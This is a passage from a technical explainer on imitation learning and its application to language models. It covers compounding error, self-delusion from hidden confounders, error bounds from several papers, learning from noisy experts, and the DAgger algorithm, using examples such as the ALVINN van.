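# Compounding errors and self-delusion in sequence models trained on others' behavior

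## Two ways a model trained on recorded behavior can go wrong

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone else doing it, such as a driver's steering or a player's moves in a game. The program gets no score and no statement of the goal. It learns to predict what the person did in each situation, then acts on those predictions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, illustrate the appeal with robotic grasping: demonstrating a grasp is simple, while designing a numerical reward that produces one can be hard. Engineers have applied the approach to self-driving cars, helicopters and video games. The first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of human text, is also imitation learning.

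Problems start when the program goes from predicting to acting. While a person drives, a wrong prediction of their steering has no effect on the car, and the next camera image shows the road from wherever the person has steered. Once the program steers, its own output determines the next image.

### ALVINN

An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevy van. The first version did not learn from a human driver, although later work on imitation learning often cites its paper, *ALVINN*, as a founding application. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads from many positions and angles, each paired with the steering curve that would bring the van back to the road's center seven meters ahead. The network then drove the van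 at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

In the same paper, Pomerleau proposed training the network on real images while a person drove. He wrote that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the road center after a mistake.

Pomerleau described the working version in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* and again in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes, and the network learned to reproduce the person's current steering direction from each camera image. Because the person kept to the middle of the road, the recording had no images from near the edge and no examples of steering back. Pomerleau's software therefore made 14 altered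 copies of each real image, in which the van appeared further left or right. *Efficient Training* describes seven shifts to each side in steps of 0.25 meters, while *Rapidly Adapting* describes random shifts of up to 1.25 meters combined with rotations of up to six degrees. For each altered image, the software also calculated the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the person had been aiming at.

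Networks trained this way drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they met a difficult intersection, at speeds up to the van's maximum of 20 miles per hour. Neither paper reports a trial without the altered images, so it is unknown how much they contributed. The method also depended on being able to calculate the correct steering direction with simple geometry when the van was, say, a meter too far left. Few tasks have a comparable formula, and there is none for continuing a legal argument that went wrong in its third paragraph.

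### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. ALVINN's policy took an image of 30 by 32 pixels and produced an activation level for each of 30 steering directions. Pomerleau suggested reading these levels as a probability distribution over the correct direction. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one run of a task, such as the images from one drive and the steering command that followed each. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of steps in the task. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so a half-mile drive at 20 miles per hour, which takes 90 seconds, has a horizon of 2,250.

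The *expert* is whoever produced the behavior that the model learns to imitate, and need not be skilled. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy. A network that copies a driver who brakes late will also brake late.

*Behavior cloning* means learning a policy by supervised prediction of the expert's recorded actions. The learner starts with a class of candidate policies Π (for a neural network, all the possible settings of its weights) and a set of n recorded trajectories. In the version that matters most for language, it picks the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

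π̂ = argmax over π in Π of Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)

Here sₕⁱ is the situation at step h of trajectory i, and aₕⁱ is what the expert did there. The sum includes only situations the expert reached, so it leaves out any others that π̂ will reach when it acts.

*On-policy* data come from the learner's own current behavior, and *off-policy* data come from someone else's behavior or from an older version of the learner. For ALVINN, images from a human's drive are off-policy. Images recorded while the network steers are on-policy until further training changes the network, which makes them off-policy too. Pomerleau edited off-policy images to resemble what the network would encounter when steering on its own.

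The last two terms concern information missing from the record. At forks, the first ALVINN network could output two widely different directions at once, one for each branch, and the steering often swung between them. A human driver at the same fork usually knows where he is going. The images don't show his destination, so it is a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that influenced the recorded behavior but is absent from the record.

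A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which can make one evidence about the other even if neither causes the other. Suppose that roadworks close one branch of the fork each day, and the driver hears on the radio which one. The closure affects both his turn and the state of the road beyond it. In the recordings, every turn leads to open road, so a left turn is strong evidence that the left branch is open, although turning left doesn't open it.

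### Why a language model is an imitator

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a large body of human writing to make the tokens that people wrote as probable as possible.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put this into the vocabulary of imitation learning. The preceding text is the situation and the next token is the action. Appending the token to the text produces the next situation. The model is the policy, the people who wrote the training text are the experts, and the horizon is the length of the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the same correspondence in a more general form. Any model of whole texts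 factors into a chain of next-token predictions,

π(a₁, …, a_H | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · π(a_H | x, a₁, …, a_{H−1})

where x is the prompt. Taking logarithms and summing over the training texts gives exactly the behavior-cloning objective above, with "x and the tokens so far" in place of the situation.

Language researchers call this way of training *teacher forcing*. The model learns to predict each token from the true preceding tokens, not from its own. Suppose the training text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland," and the model, given the first five words, puts most of its probability on "Sydney". Training penalizes the error, but at the next step the model still receives "Canberra" as part of the preceding text. When the same model writes by itself and picks "Sydney", the word stays, and the model has to continue a sentence that names Sydney as the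 capital. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing and behavior cloning are the same procedure when the per-step loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's token.

Errors last longer in text than in driving. A driver who has drifted half a meter can steer back, and a few seconds later the camera image shows no trace of the error. A language model can write a correction, but the wrong sentence stays in the text from which it predicts everything that follows.

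The experts differ too, since ALVINN copied one driver at a time, whereas a language model copies everyone whose writing its developers collected. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that these people acted on information the model can't access, such as their intentions or emotional state. A restaurant reviewer has eaten the meal, and someone who answers a question on a programming forum may have run the code. The text contains the result but often omits how the writer came to know it. From the text alone, a model can at best learn how often writers continue in each way, averaged over everything they might have known.

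### Drift and self-delusion

The first failure is *drift*, usually called *compounding error*, which ALVINN's designer anticipated. A policy that imitates imperfectly makes a small error, which takes it into a situation somewhat unlike those in its training data. There it predicts less well and makes a larger error. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) describes how these errors accumulate over time and leave the learner in states that training never covered. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the horizon, though that bound does not hold under all conditions.

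Drift disappears if the imitator gives each action exactly the expert's probability in every situation the expert can reach. The two begin in the same kind of situation and choose their first actions with the same probabilities. If the world responds to a given action in a given situation the same way for both, their second situations also have the same probabilities, and the argument repeats up to step H. The imitator does not need to know how to recover from situations the expert never reaches, because it never reaches them either. A perfect copy of Pomerleau's driver would therefore not need the shifted images. Real copies are imperfect, but drift is mainly a problem of prediction quality, so better models and more data help reduce it.

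The argument assumes that, in the same recorded situation, an action has the same consequences for the imitator as it had for the expert. This holds if the record contains everything that affects both the expert's choice and the outcome. It fails at the fork with the roadworks. Drivers who turned left always found the road open, because they had heard about the closure on the radio. A network with no radio that turns left and right as often as the drivers did will meet the barrier on about half its trips, if the two branches are closed equally often. The images and steering commands it learned from don't show how each turn depended on that day's closure.

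Worse, the network's predictions after the turn will be confidently wrong. Having gone left, it predicts open road, because left turns and open roads always went together in the record. This second failure is *self-delusion*, in which a model takes an action it chose itself as evidence about the hidden causes that guided the expert. The model treats its own guess like an informed driver's choice, and the term doesn't imply that it has beliefs in the human sense. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the failure on a puzzle with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and distinguish it sharply from drift. DAgger, a method in which the expert comments on situations the learner itself has reached, helps less and less as the learner's predictions of the expert approach perfection. But the bias from latent variables, they write, always exists, "no matter how expressive the agent model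 is and how much data is available". Even a record of every possible sequence of events would not remove it, because the hidden factor influenced the experts in each sequence.

When a language model writes a document alone, the next situation depends only on the text so far and the token it adds. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore produce documents with the same frequencies as the human ones. They would read as if an informed person had written them, but a claim about a particular restaurant's menu today would have no actual menu behind it. The mismatch shows up when something outside the model responds, such as a customer or a database. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question. People who state what is on a menu have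 usually read it, so in human text such a statement is good evidence about the menu. The assistant's own statement is no evidence, yet it appears in the preceding text in the same form. The conversation is invented, and whether trained language models make this error is an empirical question.

A gap in the record doesn't always cause self-delusion. If the observations reveal the hidden factor soon enough, the difference between the expert's choice and the model's guess becomes very small, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. On a single-lane road, the camera showed ALVINN nearly everything that mattered to the driver's steering, so drift was the main danger, and self-delusion would have required something like the fork. Rohatgi and colleagues discuss an intermediate case as a source of compounding error: the expert's choice depends on the whole history, but the model's design lets it use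 only the current situation. A more capable model could use that history because it is in the record. Self-delusion in the strict sense occurs only when the expert's choice depends on information that no model could find in the record.

### What one's own actions might supply

The two problems need different remedies. To correct drift, a learner needs examples of the situations its own actions lead to, which Pomerleau could create artificially by shifting camera images. Shifted images of the fork would not help with self-delusion. There, the learner needs the hidden information, or a way to distinguish its own choices from the expert's when it draws inferences. One obvious way to get the information is to act and observe the result. A network that turns left and meets a barrier learns something about that day's roadworks that it could not have learned from any driver's record.

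Some researchers make a much broader claim for learning from one's own actions. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning (in which programs learn from the rewards their own actions bring), wrote in 2025 that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They are concerned with surpassing human experts. The two failures raise a narrower question, even for a learner that is only meant to match experts. The question is whether learning from others' records leaves out something that a learner can get only from its own actions, and if so, how much of it the learner can recover through better prediction, an expert's comments or better treatment of its own actions.

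## How small errors grow over a long task, and when they do not

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the standard account of why drift can make total error grow as fast as the square of the horizon. Most later disagreement is about what its calculation assumes about the learner.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total penalty over H steps is at most H. The expert always chooses the same action in the same situation. The learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert visits.

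Let the expert and the learner start in the same situation and face the same chance events, so that the same action takes both to the same next situation. Until the learner first departs from the expert's choice, the two runs are identical and cost the same. Write εₜ for the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert at step t of the expert's run. The first disagreement then falls on step t with probability at most εₜ. After it, the learner may be in situations the expert never visited, where ε puts no limit on its mistakes. The only safe assumption is that it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. Adding up over all steps gives

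extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σₜ εₜ = H · Hε = εH²

because ε is the average of the H values εₜ. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps left to pay for it.

A task with only three situations reaches this bound. In "start", the expert's action leads to "on track", where the expert stays. The other action leads to "off track". An expert who was off track would go straight back, but the expert is never there, so the record has no example of it. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in "start" with probability εH, makes no mistakes on track, and never gets back from off track. Its average error rate over the H situations of an expert run is εH/H = ε. Each step on which the learner's action differs from what the expert would do there has a cost of 1. With probability εH the learner is wrong on all H steps, so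 its expected cost is εH². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the cost in Ross and Bagnell's own example as (1 − εH) times the expert's cost plus εH², which equals εH² when the expert's cost is zero.

### What recovery is worth

An error rate of 0.001 means that the learner matches the expert 999 times in 1,000. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the calculation in which the learner errs with probability ε at each step and is lost for good after its first error. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected cost is

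Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1) = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε.

With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4.9 at H = 100 and about 368 at H = 1,000, so making the task ten times longer makes the total about 75 times larger. The general bound, εH², is 10 and 1,000 for these lengths. The actual figures are lower because an error late in the run can affect only the few steps that remain, and because about 37 percent of the 1,000-step runs contain no error.

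If the learner instead recovers after one step, each error adds 1 to the cost, and the expected cost is εH, or 0.1 at H = 100 and 1 at H = 1,000. To keep the expected cost of a 1,000-step task to 1, a learner that recovers after one step needs an error rate of 0.001, while one that never recovers needs an error rate of about 0.000002.

The second of the two examples that Ross and colleagues cite for the quadratic growth, by Kääriäinen (2006), lies between these extremes and is closer to text. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before and errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct. The expected number of mistakes when it reads its own output is

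H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

The same formula describes a sequence built from two symbols in which a mistake inverts everything that follows until another mistake inverts it back. At ε = 0.001, it gives an average of about 4.7 wrong symbols over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. The accidental corrections help only on long sequences, and only a little.

*Recoverability*, written μ, measures how much a single wrong action costs if the expert takes over afterwards. Foster and colleagues define it with rewards instead of costs. Let Q(x, a) be the total reward that the expert would collect from situation x onward if the first action were a and the expert chose all the later ones. Then

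μ = max over x, a and step of [Q(x, expert's action) − Q(x, a)]₊

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. A low μ means that every mistake is cheap to repair. Steering half a meter off the center of a wide road costs a few seconds of correction, whereas steering off a bridge costs the rest of the trip, and one such possibility is enough to make μ large. The definition covers the worst action in the worst situation, however unlikely.

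Ross and colleagues prove that, over H steps, a learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most μHε, provided that ε is the learner's error rate *in the situations it reaches itself*. They compare a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Letting the learner act for one more step changes the cost only if its action there differs from the expert's. That happens with probability εₜ, measured on the learner's own run, and adds at most μ to the cost because the expert takes over right afterwards. Going from an all-expert run to an all-learner run takes H such changes, which together add at most μHε.

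The three-situation task has μ = 1, since an expert who took over off track would return immediately. Behavior cloning can still lose εH² there. A low μ means a way back exists, but the learner can't learn it from a record of an expert who never strays. DAgger instead supplies training data from the situations the learner itself reaches.

### How bad the worst case is

Both bounds take ε as given and leave open how large it will be for a learner trained on a certain number of recordings, which matters a great deal. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behavior cloning loses nothing if it has a single expert trajectory. The same is true of the three-situation task, because one recording contains the right action for "start" and a learner that copies it never goes off track. Ross and Bagnell's example shows how much a learner with error rate ε might lose, but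 behavior cloning would not produce that learner.

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any learner could do with N expert trajectories of H steps each, in a world with a finite number |S| of situations and an expert whose choice may depend on the step as well as the situation. For an expert who does not randomize, behavior cloning loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N, and no method can guarantee anything better. In the worst case, the loss still grows with the square of H even if the learner spends N episodes acting in the world and asks the expert what to do in each situation it visits. In situations that never come up in those N runs, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, and in the proof's construction a wrong guess loses all reward for the rest of the run. A learner that knows how the world responds to each action can reduce the loss to at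 most the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N.

This worst case has two features that real tasks need not have. First, mistakes cannot be repaired. Foster and colleagues credit Rajaraman's group with a proof that, in the same setting, interaction does improve the loss from the order of H² to μH when errors are recoverable. Second, the learner has to learn each step separately, so knowing how to steer in the first minute of a drive would not help in the second minute. Neural networks usually apply the same weights at every step.

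### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

Foster and colleagues stop analyzing each step separately and get a much better result for ordinary behavior cloning with log loss, the objective that language models train on. Their result requires that the total reward over a run has a fixed maximum R, that the class of candidate policies Π contains the expert, and that the policy shares its parameters across steps, so that Π does not grow with the length of the task.

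The older analysis bounds the average error per step and multiplies it by the number of steps, because an error at any step might ruin the run. The new analysis works directly with the fraction of runs that contain an error. For two policies π and π′, let ρ(π ‖ π′) be the probability that π′ would pick a different action from π at least once during a run of π.

1. If the learner agrees with the expert at every step, the two get the same reward. Otherwise the learner loses at most R. Its expected loss is therefore at most R · ρ(expert ‖ learner).

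2. The quantity ρ has the same value whichever policy is acting. The probability that both policies choose the same actions all the way through a particular run is the product, over all steps, of the learner's probability for the action, the expert's probability for it, and the world's probability for the next situation. Swapping the two policies leaves that product unchanged. Errors on the expert's runs thus translate into errors on the learner's own runs at no extra charge, and this is the point at which the older analysis picked up a factor of H.

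3. Minimizing log loss is the same as choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable, since the world's own probabilities don't depend on the policy. Standard statistics then limits how far the learner's distribution over whole runs can be from the expert's. With n recordings, the squared Hellinger distance Σ(√P − √Q)², which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical, is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

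4. For an expert who does not randomize, ρ is at most four times this distance.

Putting the steps together, the expected loss is at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, in which H does not appear. To take some numbers, suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and δ = 0.05. The learner then loses at most 0.14 of a reward relative to the expert, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. (Neural networks have infinitely many candidate policies, and the theory replaces log|Π| with another measure of how flexible the class is.)

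The loss of 368 steps above assumes a fixed error rate per step, while this calculation fixes the number of full recordings. A learner that errs independently with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps spoils 63 percent of its runs. A learner that chooses from a class of a million policies using 1,000 full recordings would, with 95 percent confidence, spoil no more than 14 percent. Under these conditions, ε does not stay at 0.001 as the task gets longer. Longer recordings contain more examples, and if the errors are spread evenly, the error rate per step falls about as fast as the number of steps rises.

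The result weakens when one of the conditions on reward or shared parameters fails. For an expert who does not randomize, the number of recordings that behavior cloning needs grows as follows:

| | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | no growth with H | H |
| Reward up to 1 at every step | H | H² |

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the setting in the bottom right cell. Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve the bound in the bottom left cell in general. They construct a task with two situations, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1 in which every method, interactive or not, loses at least on the order of H/n. When each step has its own policy, interaction can replace R with μ in the bound, which makes the bound much smaller when mistakes are easy to repair.

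Human writers do randomize, in that they can continue the same text in many ways. The guarantee is weaker for such experts. With n recordings, the loss shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The loss still doesn't depend on the task length H when the total reward is bounded, as when a reader marks a whole answer right or wrong. But with a separate reward at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H², and in the worst case interaction with the expert does not prevent this.

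### Walker2d, BeamRider and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training a neural network as the expert, recording its runs, and training a second network of the same architecture from scratch to imitate it. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1 at every horizon.

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right, with 17 numbers for each observation and six for each action. In BeamRider, an Atari game scored by how many enemies the player destroys, the network sees the screen and picks one of nine actions. The imitator's shortfall was about the same at every horizon in Walker2d and became slightly smaller as the horizon increased in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that the BeamRider imitator improved because longer recordings contain more data.

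In the language experiment, by contrast, the shortfall grew with the length of the completion when the number of recordings was held fixed. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) received an unfinished string of round, square and curly brackets and had to close them all in the correct order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The paper's introduction describes performance on this task as largely independent of H, but the detailed results do not support that.

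Their explanation is that longer bracket strings are also harder, so the policy has to be more complex and log|Π| grows with H. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices, and this product did grow with H. It grew much less in a simple driving game, where the shortfall also rose only slightly. The explanation is plausible, but the bracket experiment did not vary difficulty and length separately, so it can't distinguish their effects. The bracket result is also the one that should worry anyone applying the theorem to text, because a long proof is usually harder than a short one, whereas walking for 500 steps is much like walking for 50.

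All of these experiments used imitators with the same architecture as the expert, so the imitator could in principle copy the expert exactly. They test the theorem under its own conditions, but do not show whether those conditions hold in practice.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Suppose a driver always passes nine identical traffic lights and turns left at the tenth. The learner sees only the current camera image, so it can't count the lights. The policy that best fits the recordings turns left at each light with probability 1/10, so it turns at the correct light on 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4 percent, of its trips. If the turn were at the third light, the figure would be about 15 percent. More recordings would not help, and no other policy that uses only the current image does better. The success rate falls as the route gets longer because no policy of this kind can reproduce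 the expert's behavior.

Theorists call it *misspecification* when no policy in the learner's class matches the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common sources: a robot that has fewer sensors than the person demonstrating the task, and a small language model that imitates a large one. Foster and colleagues treat the subject briefly and find that whether the horizon H appears in the loss of reward depends on how one measures the mismatch. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε_apx of steps, behavior cloning that minimizes the number of disagreements can lose on the order of RH · ε_apx, however many recordings it has. If ε_apx instead measures the mismatch between whole runs, the corresponding loss of reward for behavior cloning trained with log loss is on the order of R · ε_apx. The second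 formula has no H, but small mismatches at every step can add up over a run, so ε_apx itself can grow with the horizon.

Rohatgi and colleagues use a fairer standard, comparing the trained model with the best model in its class instead of with the expert. They find that next-token prediction can do worse than that best model by a factor that grows with the length of the text, H. A more robust version of the objective limits the factor to roughly H, and they prove that no objective of the next-token type can do better. The data contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computing power to stay within a constant factor of the best model. But for a simple family of models, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm gets close to that. These results matter for language models because no network matches the distribution of human text exactly, and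 the mismatch can have a larger effect in longer texts.

When the model is misspecified, interaction can also help for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the expert's first choice follows a very complicated rule but the right response at the second step is simple. A learner that only has recordings must learn the complicated rule. If it can also ask the expert what to do after its own mistakes, it can give up on the first step and learn to recover at the second. The driver who can't count lights might likewise learn to turn back on reaching an unfamiliar street. Foster and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and it is hard to say how often real tasks have this structure.

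### Continuous actions

The argument about whole runs requires the learner's action to match the expert's exactly. Tokens can match exactly, but steering angles almost never agree to the last decimal place. If the expert's angle in each situation is a single exact number, even an excellent copy disagrees at nearly every step, so ρ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

With continuous actions, the accumulated error depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by λ and adds a new error e. After H steps, the deviation is e(λᴴ − 1)/(λ − 1). With e = 1 millimeter and λ = 0.9, it never exceeds 1 centimeter. With λ = 1.05, it reaches about 2.6 meters after 100 steps and about 350 meters after 200, much faster than quadratic growth in H. λ depends on the machine and on how the learner reacts when it is slightly off course. An expert who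 stays on course demonstrates little about how to correct such deviations.

Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can compound exponentially even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself and the expert's behavior is smooth and free of randomness. On some such tasks, every smooth, non-random imitator makes errors in action that are larger than its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings. It does not cover policies that change abruptly, use the history or randomize in a way that depends on the situation. It also does not apply when the data are spread widely enough around the expert's path, as Pomerleau's shifted camera images were.

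Walking in Walker2d also involves continuous actions, but the shortfall did not grow between 50 and 500 steps, so the exponential worst case is not typical of every control task. Foster and colleagues say their theory still lacks, among other things, assumptions from control theory that deal with this kind of instability.

### Noise from training

A further assumption is that training finds the best policy in the class. In practice, developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small random batch of examples, so the weights never settle completely. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* reports that in behavior cloning, the prediction loss hardly changed from one update to the next, but the reward over a long run swung sharply. Tiny changes in the weights caused tiny changes in each action, which unstable dynamics then amplified.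 Averaging the weights over many recent updates reduced the swings considerably, while several other standard remedies did not.

The theory of Foster and colleagues allows for imperfect training, but the error it tolerates per step shrinks as the task gets longer. If log loss ends up above its minimum by ε_opt per recording, the guarantee allows an additional loss on the order of R · ε_opt. Because ε_opt is summed over all the steps of a run, an excess of 0.001 per step, which would be hard to see on a training curve, adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps. For a task with R = 1, that makes the guarantee empty.

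One experiment illustrates how hard it is to judge a policy from its prediction loss. It followed a single training run on Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps each. When the policy was trained with log loss, the loss on held-out recordings was a good guide to the reward. With squared error, a group of policies had nearly the same held-out loss but noticeably different rewards. The estimated distance between whole runs predicted the reward in both cases.

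### An expert who makes mistakes

All the results so far compare the learner with the expert as recorded, including the expert's mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study the case where the learner should do better than the record. They want to explain why on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student model wrote, often beats training on the teacher's own text. Misspecification can't explain this when teacher and student have the same architecture, and without misspecification, interaction has no general advantage under the theory of Foster and colleagues.

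In one setting, the learner tries to match the reward of a clean expert it never observes directly. At each step, the expert it does observe follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. Even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution exactly, the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps H, in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ᴴ apart from a small extra factor. A matching lower bound shows that no method that uses only recordings can avoid this growth in the worst case.

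If each action is independently corrupted with probability η, a run of H steps contains no corrupted action with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. In the worst case, the steps after a corrupted action reveal nothing about the clean expert, so the learner has to wait for clean runs and needs about 1/(1 − η)ᴴ times as many recordings. With η = 0.01 and H = 100, about 37 percent of recordings are clean, and the learner needs about 2.7 times as many. With H = 1,000, only about one recording in 23,000 is clean. This penalty becomes serious once η is well above 1/H, when a typical recording contains several mistakes.

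If the learner acts and the noisy expert only labels each situation with the action it would choose, an expert mistake spoils just one label, because the learner's own action determines the next situation. Sriraman and colleagues use this in an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning). It starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round it acts according to the weighted mixture and collects the noisy expert's choice in each situation it reaches. It then raises the relative weight of the candidates that best predict those choices, after allowing for the known noise. At the end it picks one round at random and returns the mixture from that round.

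For NAIL, the number of rounds grows with H², not exponentially. An exponential eventually overtakes a square, but not necessarily at the horizons that matter in practice. The table gives the leading factors in both methods' guarantees for an arbitrary clean expert with η = 0.01. It omits constants and terms common to both methods, so only the comparison between columns is meaningful.

| Horizon | Recordings only | NAIL |
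|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 10,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 2,000 | 54 billion | 4.1 million |

At 100 steps, the guarantee for plain recordings is better than the one for interaction. The two are close at 1,000 steps, and at 2,000 recordings are hopeless. The case for interaction is stronger if the clean expert does not randomize, which is a reasonable assumption for a problem with one correct derivation. A variant of NAIL for that case does not need to know the noise, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of steps H grows, provided that the noise is not too frequent and does not favor one particular wrong action. The factor of roughly 23,000 at H = 1,000 then falls to about 1.

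In the first experiment, a small transformer adds 31 digits between 0 and 6, writing down the running total modulo 7 after each one. The expert does this perfectly. A noisy version of the expert replaces each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and once a total is wrong, all the later ones are random too. Only about 0.3 percent of the noisy recordings have no mistake. Behavior cloning learned fastest when the expert was clean. With the noisy expert, it learned nothing useful from 3 million recordings, while two practical versions of NAIL, which differ in how they measure the mismatch between student and expert, reached perfect accuracy.

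Ordinary on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy expert, so interaction alone was not enough. It differs from the practical versions of NAIL mainly in that the student samples each token from its own probabilities, whereas in NAIL the student always picks its most probable token. In this experiment the teacher's feedback becomes random as soon as the student makes a mistake of its own, so a student that samples soon stops getting useful feedback. A little randomness in the student's choice of tokens did no harm, but larger amounts did.

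This noise is designed to be a worst case, and the theory's exponential penalty depends on mistakes being that destructive. Sriraman and colleagues varied the number of digits and the noise level, and in some intermediate settings behavior cloning learned faster from a slightly noisy expert than from a clean one. Mild mistakes may expose the learner to situations just off the expert's path, much as Pomerleau's altered images did.

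The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million. Sriraman and colleagues produced noise by raising the teacher's *temperature*, which flattens its probabilities so that it picks unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 1 the teacher solved about 60 percent of the problems, and at temperature 4 it solved none and often produced random characters. The untrained student solved 9 percent.

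With the temperature-1 teacher, all the interactive methods clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40 percent. That gap can't come from added noise and probably reflects the student's smaller size, which makes this a case of misspecification as well. With the temperature-4 teacher, behavior cloning and ordinary distillation ended at zero, below the student's starting point. NAIL still learned something, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to the main text, only one of its two versions succeeded, while according to the appendix, both improved on the untrained student.

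## DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

NAIL has the same basic plan as a much older method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011.

### The algorithm

DAgger runs for N rounds and keeps one growing dataset.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any first policy, π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢ · expert + (1 − βᵢ) · π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert controls the action with probability βᵢ, and the learner controls it otherwise.
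3. Let πᵢ act for one or more full runs, and record every situation it reaches.
4. Ask the expert for its choice of action in each recorded situation, including those where the learner was in control.
5. Add these labeled situations to the ones from all earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After round N, return whichever π̂ᵢ does best on a validation test.

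Ross and colleagues typically set β₁ = 1, so the first round is behavior cloning. For the later rounds, the theory requires only that the average of the βᵢ, the expert's share of control, goes to zero. The simplest version gives the learner full control from the second round on. A gradual handover can save labels that would otherwise go to situations a poor early policy reaches but later policies never do.

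### One round with a drifting car

Suppose a road slopes to the right, so that a car slides 10 centimeters toward the verge every second unless the driver corrects for it. Each second, the driver steers 10 centimeters to the left, plus half of the car's distance from the center. In the first round she drives for a minute, and the car never leaves the center. All 60 recorded images have the same label, 10 centimeters left, so the data contain no example of the correction growing with distance. The learner fits them slightly badly and always steers 8 centimeters left. Its car drifts 2 centimeters a second and reaches a verge 1.5 meters away after 75 seconds.

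In the second round, the learner drives for a minute and records 60 images as the car drifts from the center to 118 centimeters out. The driver labels each image with the steering she would choose, such as 20 centimeters left when the car is 20 centimeters out and 60 when it is a meter out. To fit all 120 images from both rounds, the learner has to steer harder the further out it is. Even if it corrects only half its distance from the center, and still steers 2 centimeters too little everywhere, the car stops drifting 4 centimeters out, where the correction makes up for the missing 2 centimeters. The error at each step is as large as before, but the errors no longer accumulate.

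In the third round the car stays within those 4 centimeters, and the new images look much like the first 60. A learner retrained on them alone could forget how to return from further out and start drifting again, so DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds.

### The no-regret argument

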